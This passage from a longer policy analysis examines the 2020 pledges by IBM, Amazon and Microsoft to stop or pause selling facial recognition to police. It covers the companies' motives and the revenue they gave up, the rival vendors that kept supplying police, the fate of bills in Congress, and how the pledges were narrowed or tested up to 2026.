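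IBM has the best claim to have acted on conscience, since it gave up research and all sales when most campaigners were asking only for an end to government sales. But it also had business reasons to leave. Its product had shown the widest accuracy gap between darker women and lighter men in *Gender Shades*. IBM tried to fix this by collecting a million more varied faces, which led to another scandal in March 2019, when NBC revealed that the company had taken the photos from Flickr without asking the photographers or the people in them. Verdict argued that IBM could not match its rivals' image collections. According to a TechCrunch article cited in Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement*, the business was small enough that good publicity might well have been worth more to IBM than the sales.

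Concern for its reputation probably explains IBM's announcement better than it explains the exit itself. IBM had been withdrawing for months without telling the public, and a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline noted that the company did not explain why it chose that Monday to announce its exit. *U.S. tech firms are pausing facial recognition, but that creates a problem* (Meyer and Murray, 2020) quoted a statement in which Krishna came close to an explanation, saying that people were expecting companies "to take clear and definitive actions". Bernoff thought IBM had combined a moral position with a practical one, avoiding lawsuits and boycotts while gaining allies in government.

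Amazon is a better example of outside pressure working, since it had refused its critics for two years before it gave way. But it is hard to tell which pressure worked, because in the two weeks before Amazon's decision there were mass protests, a police reform bill arrived in Congress, and a competitor publicly left the business. Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy adviser, thought IBM's letter mattered most because it went to the legislators considering the bill. She argues in Berkman Klein Center's *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition* (2020) that this put Amazon "in political danger", even though IBM was not a big player in the market. If she is right, a minor player that gave up little by leaving made it riskier for a larger one to stay, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that one AI developer's pause might spread.

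Microsoft also faced pressure from its own employees. On 8 June more than 250 of them emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and asked the company to cancel its contracts with the Seattle police, according to GeekWire. Engadget's *Microsoft employees ask the company to end contracts with Seattle police* reports that they wanted it to drop other law enforcement contracts too. Nadella answered, "Yes. We have to act," according to the International Business Times, and Smith made his pledge three days after the email. The email may have influenced the timing of the pledge, but Smith promised only not to sign new contracts, which did not meet the employees' demand to end existing ones.

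Jameson Spivack, who studied police use of facial recognition at Georgetown University, gave Quartz a less flattering explanation. The public disliked the technology, he argued, and the companies feared that this would lead to a ban or a legal moratorium. By calling for regulation themselves, they could get rules they could work around and that would let them keep developing the technology. On this view, a pledge is a way for a company to gain a say in legislation.

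There was good evidence for this in Microsoft's case. After Washington State passed its law, legislators in California, Maryland, South Dakota and Idaho took up similar bills, and Quartz found that some passages matched the Washington text word for word. The ACLU of Northern California and its allies had defeated the California bill earlier in the month that Smith made his pledge. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, asked Microsoft to stop promoting bills that would "legitimize and expand" police use of face recognition. Microsoft had also opposed a moratorium in Washington State in 2019, a year before it adopted a pause that it could largely decide when to end.

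Spivack's argument accounts well for the wording of the Microsoft and Amazon announcements, both of which pointed to Congress. It does less to explain why they came in June 2020, since Smith had been asking for a law since 2018, and it hardly fits IBM, which no longer had facial recognition sales to protect. A company that sincerely believed in regulation would also have said much the same thing as one that wanted to prevent a ban, so the announcements alone can't show which motive a company had. The bills that a company supports and opposes are better evidence, and Microsoft consistently supported bills that kept the market open.

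In the same article, Maria De-Arteaga, who studies ethics in AI, said she did not think Amazon had really changed its position on police use. She predicted that within a year it would be telling critics it was following existing regulations. Congress passed no such regulations, so Amazon could not make that defense.

### A stunt or a partial victory

Fight for the Future's *Amazon and Microsoft facial recognition “moratorium” is a public relations stunt* (2020) was the harshest response. The digital rights group wanted a ban. Its deputy director, Evan Greer, predicted that Amazon would spend the year making its algorithms more accurate, and so better for surveillance, and would then lobby for friendly rules. She took the company's offer to "help if requested" as a sign that its lawyers wanted to help write those rules.

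This objection is purely about police power. Someone worried about wrongful matches would welcome a year of improvements to Rekognition, but for Greer those improvements made the pause worse than useless.

Bailey (2020), in the libertarian magazine Reason, also thought Amazon and Microsoft had stopped too late in the process. He wanted both to abandon development of the technology, as IBM had. In his letter to Bezos, Gomez complained that too many corporate gestures after Floyd's murder had been "performative at best", and he counted Amazon's call for regulation among them.

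EFF also claimed some credit for activists, opening its response with "Activism is working", but it called Amazon's moratorium a "half-step" that the company should make permanent. It added that Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, still had partnerships with more than 1,300 police departments, which could ask residents in bulk for their footage. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of Northern California was glad that Amazon had moved but wanted a blanket moratorium on police use of the technology until its dangers had been fully addressed. Cagle welcomed the companies' action "as little and as late as it may be".

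Kade Crockford, who ran the technology programme at the ACLU of Massachusetts, told Salon (2020) that the ACLU had not expected Amazon to agree when it first asked the company to stop selling to the government. Crockford later described the pledges as "real action" that followed from the protests and years of earlier campaigning.

The two camps disagreed less than their statements suggest. Greer admitted that the announcements were a sign of how politically toxic facial recognition had become, and the ACLU and EFF agreed with her that the companies had not done enough. All of them wanted legislators to act, and the pledges gave them a new argument. On the day of Smith's interview, Cagle argued that if even the makers would not sell the technology to police, lawmakers could no longer deny the threat. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, similarly expected people to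 cite IBM's halt to research as evidence that something was unsavoury about the business.

Jim Burch, head of the National Police Foundation, applauded IBM but hoped it would keep working with police. *Microsoft Gets Backlash on Plans To Limit Facial Recognition Sales to Police* (Bekker, 2020), published the day after Microsoft's pledge, reported that Richard Grenell, who had recently been President Trump's acting director of national intelligence, tweeted that the government should ban Microsoft from federal contracts for refusing to sell to police, and that Trump retweeted him. Such a ban could have cost Microsoft far more business than the pledge did. Smith played down the call for a ban and said he had not spoken to Trump about it.

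### Smith's warning about ceding the market

In the interview where he made the pledge, Smith warned against relying on pledges. He said it would not serve the country or its Black citizens if all the responsible companies were to "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand", and that Congress had to act as well. Nadella repeated the point to a conference of computer vision researchers on 16 June. He said that without a strong national law there would be "responsible companies leaving the market and others stepping in", as GeekWire reported.

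Meyer and Murray took this to be about China, where the government had made AI a national priority and worried less about privacy. But Smith was talking about companies "in the country", and police departments had other American vendors to choose from. Inioluwa Raji, who had audited Amazon's software with Buolamwini, shared Smith's concern about these vendors but thought the large companies could make the problem worse. She told Quartz that if they used their lobbyists to weaken regulation, even a smaller firm such as Clearview AI could do whatever it wanted.

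Smith's warning repeats the substitution argument, and it is plausible as a prediction. If careful vendors leave the market to careless ones, police may end up with worse software and fewer conditions on its use. Microsoft could fairly say that its product was good. It was the only one of the three companies that had submitted algorithms to NIST, whose 2018 tests ranked them first or second on most measures among submissions from about 150 companies, according to FedScoop. But NEC had also done very well in NIST's tests, so the departing companies were not the only ones with good software.

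The warning was also odd as a comment on Microsoft's own pledge. Microsoft had no police departments as customers, so other vendors already had that market and its promise gave up no existing business. The argument fits Amazon better, since Amazon did have police customers to lose.

Smith assumed that a responsible company does some good by staying in the market, presumably because it can refuse the worst uses, as Microsoft had done with the California agency. But if police can easily switch to another vendor when a company refuses to sell, they can also switch when it attaches conditions they dislike. The ease of switching therefore weakens the case for staying as much as the case for leaving. If Smith's warning is right, the rules have to cover every vendor, and a ban on police use would do that just as well as the regulation he preferred.

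## What the companies gave up and who sold to the police instead, 2020 to 2021

IBM had been winding down its facial recognition business for months, Microsoft had no US police departments as customers, and Amazon's best-known police customer paid it about $7 a month. This weakens Smith's warning about ceding the market, which depended on the three companies holding a good part of it.

### What the three companies earned

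CNBC reported that IBM's facial recognition business brought in no significant revenue, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Consumer Reports wrote that it trailed its competitors. IBM had recently spent $34 billion to buy the software company Red Hat, so it could easily afford to drop a product line that earned so little.

Microsoft had even less at stake. In September 2020, Access Partnership's *AP Primer to Facial Recognition Technology* credited the technology companies with having "voluntarily sacrificed revenue", but called the sacrifice small for Microsoft, which claimed never to have sold facial recognition to law enforcement. If that was true, Microsoft gave up only the chance of future sales to agencies like the one in California that it had already turned down.

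Amazon was the only one of the three companies with police customers to cut off. The Washington County sheriff's office paid $400 to load 305,000 booking photos and then $6 a month, according to an email cited in WHYY's *ACLU*. BloombergQuint's *Amazon’s AI Facial Recognition for Police Draws Ire of ACLU* put the monthly bill at $6 to $12. Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police* reported that by 2019 the office had spent about $700 on its first big upload and was paying about $7 a month. The office had logged more than 1,000 searches the year before, so each search cost roughly eight cents in monthly fees.

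If all of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States had signed up on the same terms, Amazon would have earned about $1.5 million a year in fees. With sales of $386 billion in 2020, it took in that much about every two minutes. Large city forces would have searched more often than a sheriff's office in Oregon, and scanning live video would have cost more than searching photos. But even a total a thousand times larger would have been less than half a percent of Amazon's sales.

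Amazon probably lost money on its other known police customer, the city of Orlando, Florida. It promised Orlando free consulting to build a trial system that would search live footage from the city's cameras, according to ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*. The papers listed in MuckRock's public records request *Facial recognition software and marketing* (2019) include terms for a private beta, a test of unreleased software. Amazon flew teams to Orlando at no cost to the city, Orlando Weekly reported, but technical problems marred the 15-month pilot, and the police decided not to adopt the system.

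It isn't clear how many other police customers Amazon had. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, searched public records and found only these two American agencies using or testing Rekognition, according to *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year* (Pisani and O'Brien, 2020). Quartz wrote that Amazon sold Rekognition to "several" agencies. Amazon had not named them, according to The Nation Thailand's *Amazon bans police use of its facial-recognition technology for a year*.

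Andy Jassy, who ran AWS, said in a September 2019 interview, published as FRONTLINE's *Andy Jassy*, that not many police departments used its facial recognition service and that he did not think Amazon knew the total. This is believable, because customers could combine any of AWS's 165 services. But if Amazon did not know which customers were police, it would have had trouble cutting them all off nine months later.

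Some commentators judged what the companies gave up by the size of the whole market. Futurum Group's *IBM, Microsoft and Amazon Suspend Police Access to Facial Recognition Tech* warned that the suspensions could hurt the companies financially because the global facial recognition market was on track to reach $8 billion by 2022. The industry survey cited by the National Academies put that market at about $4 billion in 2020. The two estimates may not count the same things, so they are poor evidence that the market was about to double.

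Both figures cover far more than sales to American police, so they overstate what the companies gave up. Even the full $4 billion was less than 1% of the three companies' combined revenue. Microsoft reported $143 billion for its financial year to June 2020, and IBM reported about $74 billion for 2020.

Amazon expected more business from police than it was getting. The Daily Herald reported that the sheriff's office was helping to refine a system that Amazon hoped to sell across the country. Agencies in California and Arizona had contacted the office to ask about Rekognition, as had several fusion centres, which collect information and share it between local and federal agencies. Amazon offered to put the office in touch with other government customers. Police facial recognition might have become lucrative for Amazon, but in June 2020 the company was giving up only that possibility and a few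 very small payments.

### Who already supplied the police

American police had used facial recognition for years before Amazon offered it. A 2016 study by Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology found that one in four state or local police departments had access to the technology, according to CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020). The first police agency known to use Amazon's Rekognition started in 2017. The FBI ran more than 52,000 searches in one financial year, about fifty times as many as Washington County logged in 2018.

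In a 2019 report cited by CNN, the research firm Gartner counted more than 80 vendors of facial recognition or verification worldwide. Many of the companies with the most police contracts were little known to the public. The table shows what they reported, or what others reported about them, in June and early July 2020. Most of the counts come from a Wall Street Journal article summarised in *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*.

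| Vendor | Based in | Known police customers |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | United States | 2,400 in the US and Canada |
| NEC | Japan | 20 agencies, plus others through resellers |
| Idemia | France | New York police; also the State Department and the Transportation Security Administration |
| Ayonix | Japan | 60 to 70 police contracts worldwide, a few of them in the US |
| iOmniscient | Australia | A handful in the US |
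| Herta Security | Spain | A handful in the US |
| Cognitec | Germany | No count given, but a bigger US presence than Ayonix |
| Amazon, for comparison | United States | One active user and one abandoned trial found by Garvie |

These numbers are rough. Earlier in 2020, the New York Times had found that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had access to Clearview's database, according to CNN. The jump to 2,400 might reflect rapid growth or a looser definition of a customer. The figures also date from when the three companies made their pledges, so they cannot show how many police customers switched afterwards.

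Counting contracts also understates how many police could run a search, because a department can use another agency's system. The Michigan State Police system used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing, a small Colorado firm. None of the three companies that made pledges had supplied its software. The system led to the Detroit arrest that the ACLU called the first known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition.

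NEC, Clearview, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient all said they would keep working with police. Several executives told CNN that their larger rivals had acted for political reasons. Sadi Vural, the chief executive of Ayonix, called police departments "good customers" and saw no reason to refuse them. These were statements of intent made within about a month of the pledges, but there was little reason to doubt them.

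Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at Gartner, explained the difference between the two groups in commercial terms. He said Amazon, Microsoft and IBM were innovators but "not very significant players in the product market", while facial recognition was the specialists' main business. POGO's *What Comes After Big Tech’s Halt in Facial Recognition Sales?* also described vendors with only police customers as unlikely to stop selling.

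This explanation fits Clearview and Cognitec better than NEC, which National Law Review called a tech giant. NEC could presumably have survived without American police contracts. It also had a lower public profile in the United States than Amazon and had not faced a two-year campaign. So a company's willingness to give up a product probably depends on its exposure to criticism as well as on how much the product earns.

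### How much substitution could offset

When a vendor stops selling to the police, customers switching to a rival can cancel out most of the effect. In an invented example, police run 100 searches, ten of them with software from a vendor that then leaves the market. If 80% of that vendor's customers switch to a rival and search as often as before, eight of the ten searches still happen and total use falls by 2%.

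In general:

Fall in total use = the departing vendor's share of use × the fraction of its customers who do not switch

A vendor's exit therefore cannot reduce total use by more than the vendor's share, even if none of its customers switch. Nobody has published a reliable figure for Amazon's share, but Ingelbrecht and Garvie both thought it was small. Garvie told Pisani and O'Brien that the moratorium was an important symbolic step but did not really change the landscape, because Amazon was "not a major player".

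The formula assumes that customers who switch will use the new product just as they used the old one, which could make its result too high or too low. Washington County searched about 300,000 of its own mugshots, while Clearview had a database of 3 billion images taken from the internet. A sheriff who switched to Clearview could run the same number of searches against ten thousand times as many photographs, including those of people who had never been arrested. If the sheriff switched to NEC instead, the searches would still be of mugshots, but with an algorithm that had done well in NIST's tests, to which Amazon had not submitted Rekognition.

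Washington County did not switch suppliers at first. After Amazon's announcement, the sheriff's office said it was suspending its use of facial recognition indefinitely. Other suppliers were available. The police in Gresham, on the other side of Portland, had bought similar software from a different company in April 2018, according to the Willamette Week. Orlando had already given up Amazon's software, so in June 2020 none of Amazon's known police customers had moved to a rival. This goes against the prediction that police would switch, though Washington County is only one case.

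Price may be part of the reason. Rekognition needed no major equipment, and an agency that can spend $7 a month may not be able to afford a contract with a specialist company. Amazon's withdrawal might therefore have mattered most to small agencies that were thinking of trying facial recognition for the first time, an effect that would not show up in any company's sales figures.

Police departments that wanted a substitute could also find one easily, because rivals were already selling equivalent products on the day of the announcements. In AI development, a company's rivals can be months behind.

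### Effects beyond sales

Supporters mostly hoped the pledges would put pressure on others. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who studies facial recognition, told Consumer Reports that people could question how much IBM was sacrificing, but that the company had clearly increased "the pressure on others to do better right away". Joy Buolamwini, who led the *Gender Shades* audit, said the IBM and Amazon decisions gave the campaign more momentum. In Michigan Public's *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), she described a pause as a first step.

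There is some evidence that these decisions influenced others. Amazon and Microsoft followed IBM within three days, although the protests and the police reform bill were also putting pressure on them. Washington County suspended facial recognition altogether, which was more than Amazon required. The specialist vendors clearly did not feel enough pressure to stop.

Campaigners also cited the pledges when they urged Congress to act. On the day of Microsoft's announcement, New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) quoted Lauren Sarkesian, a lawyer at the think tank, who said the companies' acknowledgement of the civil rights problems should be a "wake-up call" to policymakers. She wanted at least a halt to police use.

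Daniel Castro, of the industry-backed think tank ITIF, drew the opposite lesson from the same week, telling Pisani and O'Brien that the lack of consistent national rules would delay getting a valuable technology to police and make communities less safe. Campaigners could cite the pause as proof that the technology was dangerous, while the industry could blame it on Congress's failure to set rules that would let sales resume. A company pledge that asks for "regulation" without saying what kind supports both arguments.

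POGO argued that even if every vendor stopped selling facial recognition, government agencies could write their own software or borrow the FBI's, so it wanted Congress to place a moratorium on use.

### What Congress did with Amazon's year

Amazon had said that it hoped a year might be long enough for Congress to pass appropriate rules. Members of Congress had already proposed several, and they differed a great deal:

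- The Justice in Policing Act, the main police reform bill, would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with their body cameras.
- A bill from Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey and Representatives Ayanna Pressley and Pramila Jayapal, introduced on 25 June 2020, would have placed a moratorium on federal use. It would also have made use by state and local police much harder.
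- A bill from Merkley and Senator Cory Booker would have required a warrant.
- A bill from Senators Chris Coons and Mike Lee would have required a warrant only when police used the technology to track someone continuously for three days or more.

POGO called the last of these a rubber stamp, because it would have left ordinary searches and live scanning of crowds unrestricted. It would not have affected Washington County's searches. Amazon never said which kind of law it would consider appropriate, so it could have cited any of them as a reason to resume sales.

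The police reform bill got furthest. The House of Representatives passed it by 236 votes to 181 on 25 June 2020, just over two weeks after Amazon's announcement. The Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2021. The House passed a new version in March 2021 by 220 votes to 212, but negotiations in the Senate collapsed that September. The main dispute was over individual officers' legal protection from lawsuits, so the facial recognition rules failed because of a disagreement that had little to do with them.

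The moratorium bill had not reached a vote in either chamber by 2024, although its sponsors introduced it again in 2021 and 2023.

The pledges did little to prompt these proposals. House Democrats introduced the police reform bill on the day of IBM's letter, before Amazon or Microsoft had announced anything, and the two warrant bills were older. Only the moratorium bill came afterwards, and Merkley had been working on the subject before June. Amazon's deadline doesn't seem to have hurried anyone either. Members of Congress had no particular reason to care when it expired, because at worst a minor supplier would return to a market that was still open.

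### Amazon's extension

Access Partnership had warned that voluntary restraint might not last without permanent regulation. Amazon's moratorium was due to expire on 10 June 2021, but on 18 May, with no federal law in place, the company said it would extend the moratorium indefinitely (ACLU of Washington, 2021).

The decision to extend the moratorium was somewhat surprising because Jassy, who was due to succeed Bezos as chief executive, had argued in 2019 that denying police modern technology was "the wrong optimization". But Amazon had so few known police customers that it lost very little business by keeping the moratorium, and ending it would have restarted a fight with civil rights groups. The small loss made the moratorium easier to extend, which is a reason not to read too much into the extension.

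Nathan Freed Wessler, a deputy director at the ACLU, welcomed it but said that the threats from police use were "identical today". He asked the Biden administration and state legislatures to end police use, whichever company sold the software. The ACLU had also recently asked the president for a moratorium on federal use.

Amazon's pledge was the only one of the three with an end date, and the indefinite extension removed that date without adding a condition for resuming sales. Computer Weekly found from archived copies of Amazon's terms of service that, from late June 2020, the moratorium had applied only to police comparing faces in criminal investigations.

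## How the company pledges held up to 2026

None of the three companies has announced an end to its 2020 pledge. When Wilding asked about the pledges in 2023 for *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, IBM claimed to be acting consistently with its commitment, Amazon confirmed that its moratorium was still in place, and Microsoft pointed to the ban on its website. These answers are mostly defensible, but only because the pledges covered less than people had assumed in June 2020. Amazon was the first to narrow its pledge, about two weeks after making it.

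### Amazon's moratorium in its contract terms

In a post on 10 June 2020, Amazon promised a moratorium on "police use" of its facial recognition technology. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, the clause limiting the moratorium to criminal investigations first appears in archived copies of AWS's service terms from 26 June.

The clause was still there in May 2026. AWS (2026) applies the moratorium to use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations". It exempts searches for missing persons. Each part of the definition limits the promise:

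- **The feature** is face comparison. Police may still use Rekognition to find weapons in a photo, or to analyse a face without comparing it with another.
- **The customers** are "police departments", which AWS does not define. The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration investigate crimes, but few people would call either a police department.
- **The purpose** is criminal investigation. A force that used face matching to control entry to its own buildings could reasonably claim that it was not investigating anybody.

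The missing definition looks odder because AWS does define a "Law Enforcement Agency" in the preceding clause, as a government body whose main job is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. That clause also sets rules for such agencies when they compare faces in criminal investigations. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone takes an action that could affect civil liberties. Sustained surveillance of a particular person needs a warrant or other independent review, except in emergencies. The agency must also tell the public that it uses facial recognition.

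A police department fits that definition, but the moratorium forbids police departments the use that the rules govern. Either the rules have no effect until the moratorium ends, or they apply to agencies that Amazon does not count as police departments. The first, more innocent reading has some support, because Amazon told its shareholders in 2022 that it had revised its legal terms on law enforcement in early 2020, before the moratorium. But in six years Amazon has not added a sentence saying whether the moratorium covers federal agencies.

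### Project Tyr and the US Marshals

That gap became important in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. The Justice Department had added the work, called Project Tyr, to the list of AI uses that federal agencies have to publish, giving its stage as "initiation". The FBI intended to customise the software to find items containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". The entry did not mention facial recognition, though "identifying information" would seem to include faces.

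Amazon replied a day later that it was false to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium. It pointed out that many Rekognition features did not compare faces and that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI breaking the rule. Both points are true, but they do not establish that the FBI complied. Computer Weekly explains that a customer needs the right permission for each function, so the FBI could search pictures for guns without using the face functions.

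Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium applied to the FBI, whether Amazon had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions, and whether local police could use them through the FBI. Amazon did not say whether the moratorium applied to the FBI. It repeated its statement, added that it supported regulation, and pointed to its service terms. The FBI declined to comment.

The FBI had been piloting Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video since 2018, according to a 2019 Nextgov report cited by FedScoop. Garvie's 2020 count of two known police customers did not include this pilot. The Justice Department would not say what became of it or whether it was the same project as Project Tyr. A heavily redacted FBI record suggests that the bureau disputed some of the reporting at the time.

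Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California thought giving the department face recognition would raise the question of whether Amazon had "engaged in deception". He understood the 2020 promise to cover law enforcement in general. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future made the more lasting point that companies can "decide the barriers of what their word means".

One entry in the Justice Department's 2025 AI inventory is harder to reconcile with Amazon's pledge. According to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, the US Marshals Service was considering Rekognition for its prisoner database. The software would index the faces already on file and compare each new prisoner against them to avoid duplicate records. The project was not yet operating, and the department left every risk management field in the entry blank.

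This is one-to-many face matching by a law enforcement agency, so Amazon cannot defend it by pointing to Rekognition's other features. The company would have to argue that the Marshals are not a police department, or that registering a prisoner is not part of a criminal investigation. Both arguments look sound under the service terms, though few readers of the 2020 post would have guessed either. Still, the use is fairly mild, since a wrong match would more likely muddle a prisoner's file than lead to a wrongful arrest. AWS did not comment on whether the use would breach the moratorium.

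### The claim about British police

Charles Forrest, a former senior account manager at AWS, has accused Amazon of breaking the moratorium, claiming in a case he brought in Britain that the company had sold Rekognition to UK police. The clause in Amazon's terms is not limited to the United States, so it would cover a British force that used face comparison to investigate crimes. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reported in June 2024 that Amazon denied the claim and said it had kept the moratorium worldwide.

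There is little public evidence. Biometric Update's *Amazon firm fired worker deserved it* reports a claim in case documents, which the publication had not verified, that the Police National Database had run Amazon's software against millions of mugshots. The National Physical Laboratory found that police searched that database with Cognitec's software, so the claim probably does not describe the regular system, though police might have run a separate trial with Amazon's.

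Amazon also told the tribunal that a self-imposed moratorium does not create a legal obligation, according to ID Tech Wire's *Amazon illegally sold facial recognition to Russia, claims former employee*. Amazon was disputing whether Forrest had identified any breach of the law, and on that narrow point it seems right. By Amazon's own reasoning, though, others could do little to enforce its pledge.

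### IBM's contract with the Home Office

On 28 June 2023, three years after Krishna's letter to Congress, IBM signed a contract with the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration and policing, to run a system that will match faces for police. Home Office (2023) valued the contract at £54.7 million, including extensions that could take it to eight years. Some early reports used the £65.7 million figure that the Home Office had given a week earlier, which was 20% higher, probably because it included value added tax by mistake.

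The Home Office divided the work into five stages:

1. IBM takes over the existing police fingerprint service, which compares marks with the prints on file.
2. The remaining police fingerprint searches move to the new platform.
3. Immigration records move across, and a face algorithm goes onto the platform. The Home Office called this stage an "enabler" for a police service named Strategic Facial Matching.
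4. Passport records and those of two other immigration programmes follow.
5. The platform provides "facial matching for law enforcement".

The plan therefore included police face searches from the beginning. Firms had to apply by 25 May 2022, so IBM was pursuing the work less than two years after the letter.

IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, told Wilding that the company no longer offered general purpose facial recognition and did not support its use for mass surveillance, racial profiling or other human rights violations. He said the platform would help police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photos. It could not take in video, which systems that pick faces out of a crowd normally need.

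Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International answered that no use of one-to-many facial recognition was compatible with human rights law, and that IBM should honour its earlier statements. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused the company of stepping over "the body and memory of George Floyd" to get the contract. Their best evidence was IBM's own description, in September 2020, of one-to-many matching as the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", racial profiling and other human rights abuses.

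IBM has a decent case on the literal wording of its pledge, because Krishna gave up only "general purpose" IBM software. A system built for one ministry to search its own records is not general purpose in the way Rekognition is, since other customers cannot sign up and use it for whatever they like. If IBM had explained in 2020 that it would still build such systems, nobody could now accuse it of breaking its word. But it didn't, and Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* notes that an IBM policy paper also used the phrase without defining it. A definition written after the contract would look like an attempt to change the terms of the pledge.

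IBM could also defend itself by pointing to the word "IBM" in Krishna's sentence, though Mufti's statement did not. The Home Office distinguished the platform from the "matching engine software" that would run on it, and Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* names Cognitec, Idemia and NEC as the suppliers of face algorithms to British police and the Home Office. If IBM only runs another firm's algorithm, it may have kept its promise to stop developing its own. This would not satisfy the critics, because the letter also opposed abusive uses of facial recognition "offered by other vendors".

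The dispute is therefore about whether searching police photos for a suspect is an abusive use. Amnesty considers every one-to-many search abusive, a consistent position but a much stricter one than Krishna took in the letter. He had asked for a national dialogue on whether American police should use the technology at all. That doubt is difficult to reconcile with helping to build a national system for another country's police, even if no sentence in the letter forbids it.

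IBM risked its reputation for a fairly small contract, worth less than £7 million a year if it runs to eight years, and much of that pays for fingerprint matching. A company's exit from a market is also easier to reverse than it appears if the company can return as a contractor without rebuilding its own product. By the time of the award, Krishna's letter seemed to be available only through the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, according to *UK signs contract with IBM to provide police with facial recognition tech*.

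Plans for the police service have grown more ambitious. The Home Office's *Strategic Facial Matching API and associated Services* (2024) describes a new national face-matching service, which would begin with searches of stored images. Police also wanted officers to be able to search faces from a smartphone, building on a mobile fingerprint check that 35 local forces already used. Mufti's assurance would not rule this out, because a photo taken in the street is not video.

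In March 2026 the minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that police would test the new national system in the coming months, backed by £26 million of investment (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). Her questioner named Idemia as the supplier of the algorithm. Neither the 2024 notice nor the minister mentioned IBM, so it is unclear how much of the police service depends on IBM's platform or whether the fifth stage has begun.

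### Microsoft's access rules

Microsoft did more than Amazon or IBM to turn its pledge into rules that could deny customers access. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) announced that, from 21 June that year, customers had to register and receive approval before using its cloud service to identify or verify faces. Existing customers had one year to apply. Microsoft now accepts only customers who work directly with its account teams, requires them to choose from a list of approved uses, and decides whether to grant access. The Rekognition clauses in Amazon's terms do not require customers to get approval in this way.

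In the same 2022 changes, Microsoft also withdrew features that it had never promised to withdraw. It stopped offering new customers software that guessed a person's emotional state, gender or age from their face, and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination. Microsoft had responded to the 2018 audit of its gender classifier by improving the classifier, and four years later it retired it for general use. It kept some of these abilities for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, which describes the world to blind people.

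In 2024 Microsoft extended its police rule to its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. These include versions of GPT-4 that interpret pictures, and a customer might try to use one for a job that Microsoft would not allow on its face service. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* reported that on 2 May the company barred use of Azure OpenAI "for facial recognition purposes by or for police departments in the United States".

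An earlier version of the change had left out the words "for facial recognition purposes". Read literally, it barred American police from using the models for anything, including summarising a report. Microsoft said it had omitted the words by mistake.

Microsoft's 2024 rules also barred "any law enforcement globally" from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as dashcams, to identify people in uncontrolled settings, Quartz reported. Smith had described refusing a similar request from California in 2019, and Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* cites a later company report of another such refusal. British police hope to let officers identify people in the street with a smartphone, which would probably break this rule if they used Microsoft's software.

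Microsoft merged its separate codes of conduct for AI services into one in February 2025 and revised it that April. The code bars facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States" and keeps the worldwide rule on mobile cameras. It covers face verification as well as identification, and the words "by or for" extend it to contractors who run searches for police. In these respects it is broader than Amazon's moratorium.

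But "state or local" leaves out federal agencies. In June 2020, a week after making the pledge, Smith avoided ruling out sales to them, and the terms now do not prohibit such sales. The company's documents are inconsistent on this. In a June 2026 copy of its guide to the face service, Microsoft warns customers not to use it for "a police department in the United States", but later refers to "state or local police". The approved uses for governments include helping law enforcement or court officials prosecute or defend a suspect who has already been caught.

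Microsoft has also loosened the condition for ending its pledge. Smith said in 2020 that Microsoft would wait for "a national law" grounded in human rights. The guide describes the announcement of 11 June 2020 as a promise to wait for "strong regulation, grounded in human rights", without the word "national". Under this wording, read literally, a state law could meet the condition. Microsoft hasn't relied on the change to end its pledge. Its rules still bar police in Washington State, where a facial recognition law that it supported was due to take effect in July 2021.

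By its own account, Microsoft has kept its pledge, and the approval process makes breaches less likely. Anyone who sets up the face service must also confirm in Microsoft's online portal that it will not be used by or for a US police department. This relies on the customer's honesty, but a police department that lied would know it was breaking a rule.

### Meta's shutdown and return

Meta, which owns Facebook, had made no pledge about police use, but in 2021 it shut down a much more widely used product, the system that recognised people in Facebook photos. It said it wanted to find "the right balance" for a technology that raised privacy and legal concerns. Meta planned to delete more than a billion face templates, according to *Meta Quietly Added Facial-Recognition Tech to Smart Glasses*, police equipment seller Chase Tactical's summary of a WIRED investigation.

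Unlike the firms that sold to police, Meta paid large settlements over its use of the technology. It settled a class action by Illinois users for $650 million, and in 2024 it paid $1.4 billion to settle claims by Texas that it had collected biometric data unlawfully.

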